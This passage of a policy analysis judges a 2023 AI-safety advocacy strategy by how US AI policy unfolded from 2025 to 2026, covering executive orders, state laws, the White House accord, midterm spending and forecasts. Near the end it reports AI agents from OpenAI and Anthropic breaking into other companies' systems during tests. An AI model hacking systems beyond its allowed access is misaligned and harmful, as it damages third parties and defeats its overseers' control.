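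| Overstating near-term dangers and regulating too early | 30 October 2023, Thierer | Put testing institutes ahead of binding rules | Undecided; depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous |
| Provoking a backlash with radical demands | April 2023, Cowen, on one proposal; 23 October 2023, Clare, on a pause | Pursue small wins | No error by the order's supporters; possible error by pause campaigners who also wanted moderate laws |
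| Demanding too little | 18 September 2023, RobBensinger | A global halt, which no government was offering | No error, except for people who thought nothing less would help |
| Employing too few advocates | Late 2023, Wasil | Longer grants and paid recruiters for advocacy groups | Probable error by funders, of unknown size |

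## How the results changed between January 2025 and December 2026

Suppose a funder judged the 2023 strategy only by its results and reconsidered her verdict after each big event in American AI policy. Between January 2025 and December 2026, her verdict would have gone from failure to recovery, back to failure, and back to recovery, even though the 2023 choices and the information behind them stayed the same.

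### Trump's first year

On 20 January 2025 she would have said that the strategy had failed. Trump had revoked its most visible gain in Washington, and the promises AI companies had made to Biden in 2023 looked uncertain too. After the election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep those promises, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). On a Lawfare podcast, a speaker looking back on 2025 called the new administration's arrival "a sea change" in how the executive branch approached AI.

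Things soon looked worse. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have closed the main American route to AI regulation that did not depend on the White House. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to the background notes to a question on Manifold. Marsha Blackburn, who had co-sponsored the bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law, proposed the amendment to remove it.

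The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws would have encouraged a funder who was counting results, but it is poor evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk. Blackburn's stated worry was that the moratorium would let technology companies exploit children and musicians. The vote also created no rules for AI companies. It left the states free to write their own, and on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder California law.

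On 11 December Trump signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. State of AI lists exceptions to the order for child safety, data centre permits and state procurement, so laws on catastrophic risk could still be challenged. The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, named California's new law as a likely target.

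By Christmas the results looked bad again, this time in the states as well. But under the Constitution a federal statute can override state law, while an executive order can't do so on its own, as Manatt explained, so the order had less legal force than the headlines suggested. Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might discourage some Republican state legislators, but that many Democratic state governments would want to oppose it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, her state's law on advanced models, that same month.

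### The turn towards oversight

In spring 2026 the White House began considering a formal government review of new models before release. Trump backed away from one draft order, then signed another on 2 June. In it, he asked companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). He also told several security agencies and the Treasury to help set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could use AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

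Biden's order required companies above the computing threshold to report their tests, while Trump's let them decline to share anything. Administration officials finished a framework for these evaluations in early August, and it was also voluntary. The official who confirmed this to CBS News for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of the framework's contents.

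In *AI*, *The Week*'s round-up of the policy change, the technology writer Mike Masnick calls Trump's plan more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's. He was responding to the version discussed in May, but Trump later signed a weaker one. Anyone who treated the May reports as a result would have had to revise their verdict within weeks.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company would put controls on its models during training and deployment, including controls against unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would check independently, and a committee of the company's directors would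 receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it isn't legally binding, though the signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told reporters he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Still, twenty months after Trump returned to office, he and the heads of the leading American laboratories had endorsed outside audits in writing. Someone judging only by results would by then have been fairly pleased with the 2023 strategy.

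### What the midterms showed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, which funds candidates who want stricter AI rules, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Two years earlier he had campaigned for a statute for the AI Safety Institute.

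The group's own record was more modest. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than \$63 million, by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed (59 per cent) won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and draws much of its money from technology investors, spent at least \$54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85 per cent) won, in a count that included two uncalled races. The opponents of strict regulation therefore had the higher win rate, though win rates do not directly measure influence.

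Win totals don't measure influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its winning candidates would have won anyway, it changed one result. Public First's winners may also have won without its help, because they ran in a very good year for Democrats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, add that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most of the general elections. The two had competed directly with each other mostly in the primaries.

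The safety side lost the biggest of those contests in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was defeated in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent \$8 million against him and Public First spent \$15 million for him. The defeat may have helped his allies, because it mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped a planned \$25 million donation to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave half of the \$80 million that Public First's political arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

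Voters were worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report from the same poll that 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher among voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

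A data centre is a building full of computers that uses a lot of electricity and often water, and people can object to one next door without any view on whether AI might escape human control. Two of the researchers' findings help to separate these worries. In August 2026 the survey team behind Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* asked 1,000 adults about data centres and let them explain their opposition in their own words. Sixty-five per cent opposed having one in their community. The reasons they gave were:

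| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Noise, appearance and other effects on daily life | 15% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Even the 13 per cent is an upper limit on concern about catastrophe among those reasons, because someone can distrust the AI industry over jobs or privacy. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use, which is close to what the strategists wanted. CBS also found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres. But a town's vote to limit construction does not require anyone to test whether a model could help make biological weapons, and the developer may build in another state.

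*How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures. Other trackers gave different totals, and some of the measures were only advisory.

Some members of the new Congress will know the subject well. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But even with 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill and every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

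Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that, after the election, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, and might advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. This is worrying given the complaints about Biden's order. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and it would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It might be a better bill but have less chance of becoming law.

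### Who has to obey

A month after the election, on 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. According to the White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but missing one does not break any law.

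The table sets a verdict on each date's results next to the legal effect of what happened.

| Date | Event | Verdict from results alone | Who had to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Failure | Companies no longer had to report under the order |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | Partial recovery | Nobody; states kept their freedom to legislate |
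| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Failure again | Federal agencies, not states or AI companies |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on early access to models | Recovery | Federal agencies; companies could refuse |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Success, if promises count | Nobody |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | Success | Nobody on model safety; some local measures restrict builders |
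| 3 December 2026 | Accord meeting | Modest progress | Nobody |

None of the seven events put a new safety duty on an AI company. In the United States, those duties came from state laws, which drew much less attention than the accord. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### What was left of the 2023 work

The U.S. AI Safety Institute continued after the order that had given it much of its work was revoked. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on voluntary standards and on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Much of its testing continued. Britain had made a similar change that February, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

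CAISI later made testing agreements with more companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first ones in August 2024, under Biden. On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?*, a machine-written market commentary that links to press reports of the deals. Of what survived at the federal level, CAISI is probably the most valuable to the strategists, because it already had people who could test advanced models, and an agency needs months or years to hire them.

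Some of the order's text survived almost word for word in California's SB 53. The order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same number and phrase to define a frontier model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also resembles the order's three examples of dangerous ability. It covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control, but only if these could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

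Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and carries civil penalties. It goes further than the order did in these respects, because the public can read the frameworks. But unlike the order, it doesn't require companies to report large computing clusters or tell the federal government about planned training runs.

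The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also used the 10²⁶ threshold, along with SB 1047's \$100 million cost test. Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. So parts of Biden's order and of a vetoed bill became law in two large states within about a year of the order's revocation. The residual value of the reporting duty was therefore probably more than the one-tenth used earlier as an illustration. Nobody could have known this in January 2024, though a strategist might have guessed that state legislators would borrow a federal definition.

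The voluntary commitments of 2023 also resemble the accord of 2026. Both include internal and external testing, and five of the accord's six companies, all but xAI, had signed Biden's commitments. Four signed in July 2023, and Nvidia signed that September in the second round, described in The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. But in 2023 the companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and to report publicly on what their systems could do. In the accord's four steps, the auditors' reports go to the company's own directors.

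The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, began to apply in August 2025 as planned. The EU then postponed the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This delay counts little against the strategists, because the postponed rules mostly concern harms other than catastrophic risk.

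### What people expected when 2026 began

Few experts expected much from Congress at the turn of the year. Scott Singer, also at the Carnegie Endowment, thought it would "remain bottlenecked, leaving states with a clear lane". David Atkinson of Georgetown University, in a collection of predictions by Tech Policy Press, expected federal policy to get worse before it got better. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Anton Leicht suggested that Democrats in Congress might be in no hurry because they doubted they could get more than California and New York had already enacted. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a lawyer writing for the Institute for Law & AI thought a deal in Congress would most likely fall through.

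The forecasting site Metaculus posted the question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* for 2026, and Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* copied the question and its rules. Both resolve Yes only if a new law or executive order puts at least one AI safety requirement on a private company because of how capable its model is. Mandatory tests, incident reports or limits on deployment would all count.

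On 8 January Manifold's price implied a 37 per cent chance, but only three people had traded, so it means very little. Metaculus would be a better guide. The forecasting contest that included the question froze everyone's forecasts on 17 January (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, 2026), but the question page displays only the current forecast, which was 21 per cent on 26 July, from 820 forecasters. By then they knew about the June order, and the page lists a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast.

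Longer-range forecasts had been falling before 2026. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35 per cent chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. By November, that forecast had fallen to 25 per cent. The Metaculus page with the November figure also showed a 5 per cent chance that companies' reporting requirements would last through 2025, down from 29 per cent in January.

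Prediction market prices moved a good deal in May. A trading bot on Manifold raised its estimate of the chance of a federal requirement from 12 to 45 per cent after news that the White House was studying a vetting system for new models. The Manifold price was 26 per cent later that month. A separate market, on whether Trump would order federal reviews before release, fell 18 points. Octagon AI attributed the fall to CAISI's new agreements, since voluntary testing made an order seem less necessary. The agreements were a success for the 2023 institute, but they could therefore also make a binding rule less likely.

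These forecasts are a reason to be cautious about claims of a great turn. Neither the June order nor the accord counts as a Yes, because both are voluntary. As of 3 December, a forecaster who doubted in January that the US government would impose a safety requirement during 2026 looked right, even though the politics had changed more than most people expected.

### What caused the turn

Comparing two dates gives the simplest evidence on causes. By December 2025 the AI Safety Institute had become CAISI, California had its law, and the advocates of 2023 were still at work. In a Gallup poll from that September, 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Yet in December Trump sent lawyers against the states, and six months later he was asking companies for early access to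 their models. The 2023 work was in place at both dates, so it can't by itself explain why he changed course.

Other things did change. In *The Week*'s round-up, Tina Nguyen of The Verge names three:

- Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities "spooked the national security apparatus";
- moves by other countries to write their own AI rules;
- the departure in March of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser and had argued for a hands-off policy.

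Cameron also reports that the release of Mythos partly inspired the draft order that Trump first abandoned.

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer. The accord's drafters included a promise that models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which reads like a direct response to these incidents. At the December meeting, the White House repeated the point in nearly the same words. This wording is about as close as public evidence gets to documenting that the incidents influenced policy, and it fits Leicht's expectation in 2024 that accidents would raise awareness regardless of what campaigners did.

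The case for the 2023 work is that officials, once frightened, chose testing before release when they could have licensed models, banned some of them or nationalised a laboratory. Such testing had been the core of the voluntary commitments and of AISI's agreements. Washington and London each had an institute dating from November 2023. The one in Washington already did such tests. London's AI Security Institute was the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with Mythos, according to Parmy Olson of Bloomberg in the same round-up.

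Some of the same people were also involved. Carson had led the letter asking Congress to authorise AISI, and Wiener had fought for SB 1047 before he wrote SB 53. Without experience of legislation in 2025, the movement would have found it harder to raise \$80 million and recruit candidates by 2026. But part of this success is explained by money from Anthropic, whose revenue grew enormously in the meantime.

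Testing before release, however, is an obvious idea for officials who fear a hacking tool, and they might have thought of it without the work of 2023. Trump turned to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other security bodies for the clearinghouse. These bodies existed long before the strategists took an interest in policy. The work of 2023 may also have delayed the government's move towards testing. Masnick recalls that Biden's cooperation with AI companies on voluntary testing drew protests from investors such as Marc Andreessen, who then backed Trump. If that cooperation pushed even a few powerful people towards an administration hostile to AI rules, the strategists helped create some of the opposition that the events of 2026 then overcame.

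On the evidence available by 3 December 2026, new capabilities and incidents probably explain most of the timing, and the 2023 work explains part of the form. The second claim is less certain. Its strongest support comes from the state laws, whose wording anyone can compare with that of Biden's order.

### Calling 2023 vindicated

If the strategists treated the 2026 turn as proof that they had been right, they would show the same outcome bias as the critics who treated January 2025 as proof that they had been wrong, and as the students who rated a surgeon's decision more highly when his patient lived. A funder in June 2023 did not know that Sacks would leave the White House in March 2026, or that a model would break into other companies' computers. If Anthropic had finished Mythos two years later, the results on 3 December 2026 might have looked much as they did a year before, and her grants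 would have been just as wise or foolish.

Even a legitimate inference from the turn is small. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the loss of Biden's order raised the chance that the strategy was flawed from 30 per cent to 37.5 per cent. Suppose that, after the incidents of 2026, a turn towards oversight had an 80 per cent chance of following a sound strategy and a 70 per cent chance of following a flawed one. The odds of a flaw then fall from 0.6 to

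0.6 × (0.70 / 0.80) = 0.525

which is a probability of about 34 per cent. The two figures are close together because frightened officials would probably have acted either way. If the turn had depended heavily on the 2023 work, the ratio would have been further from 1 and the update larger, so a supporter who wants to claim vindication first has to show how the 2023 work produced the turn.
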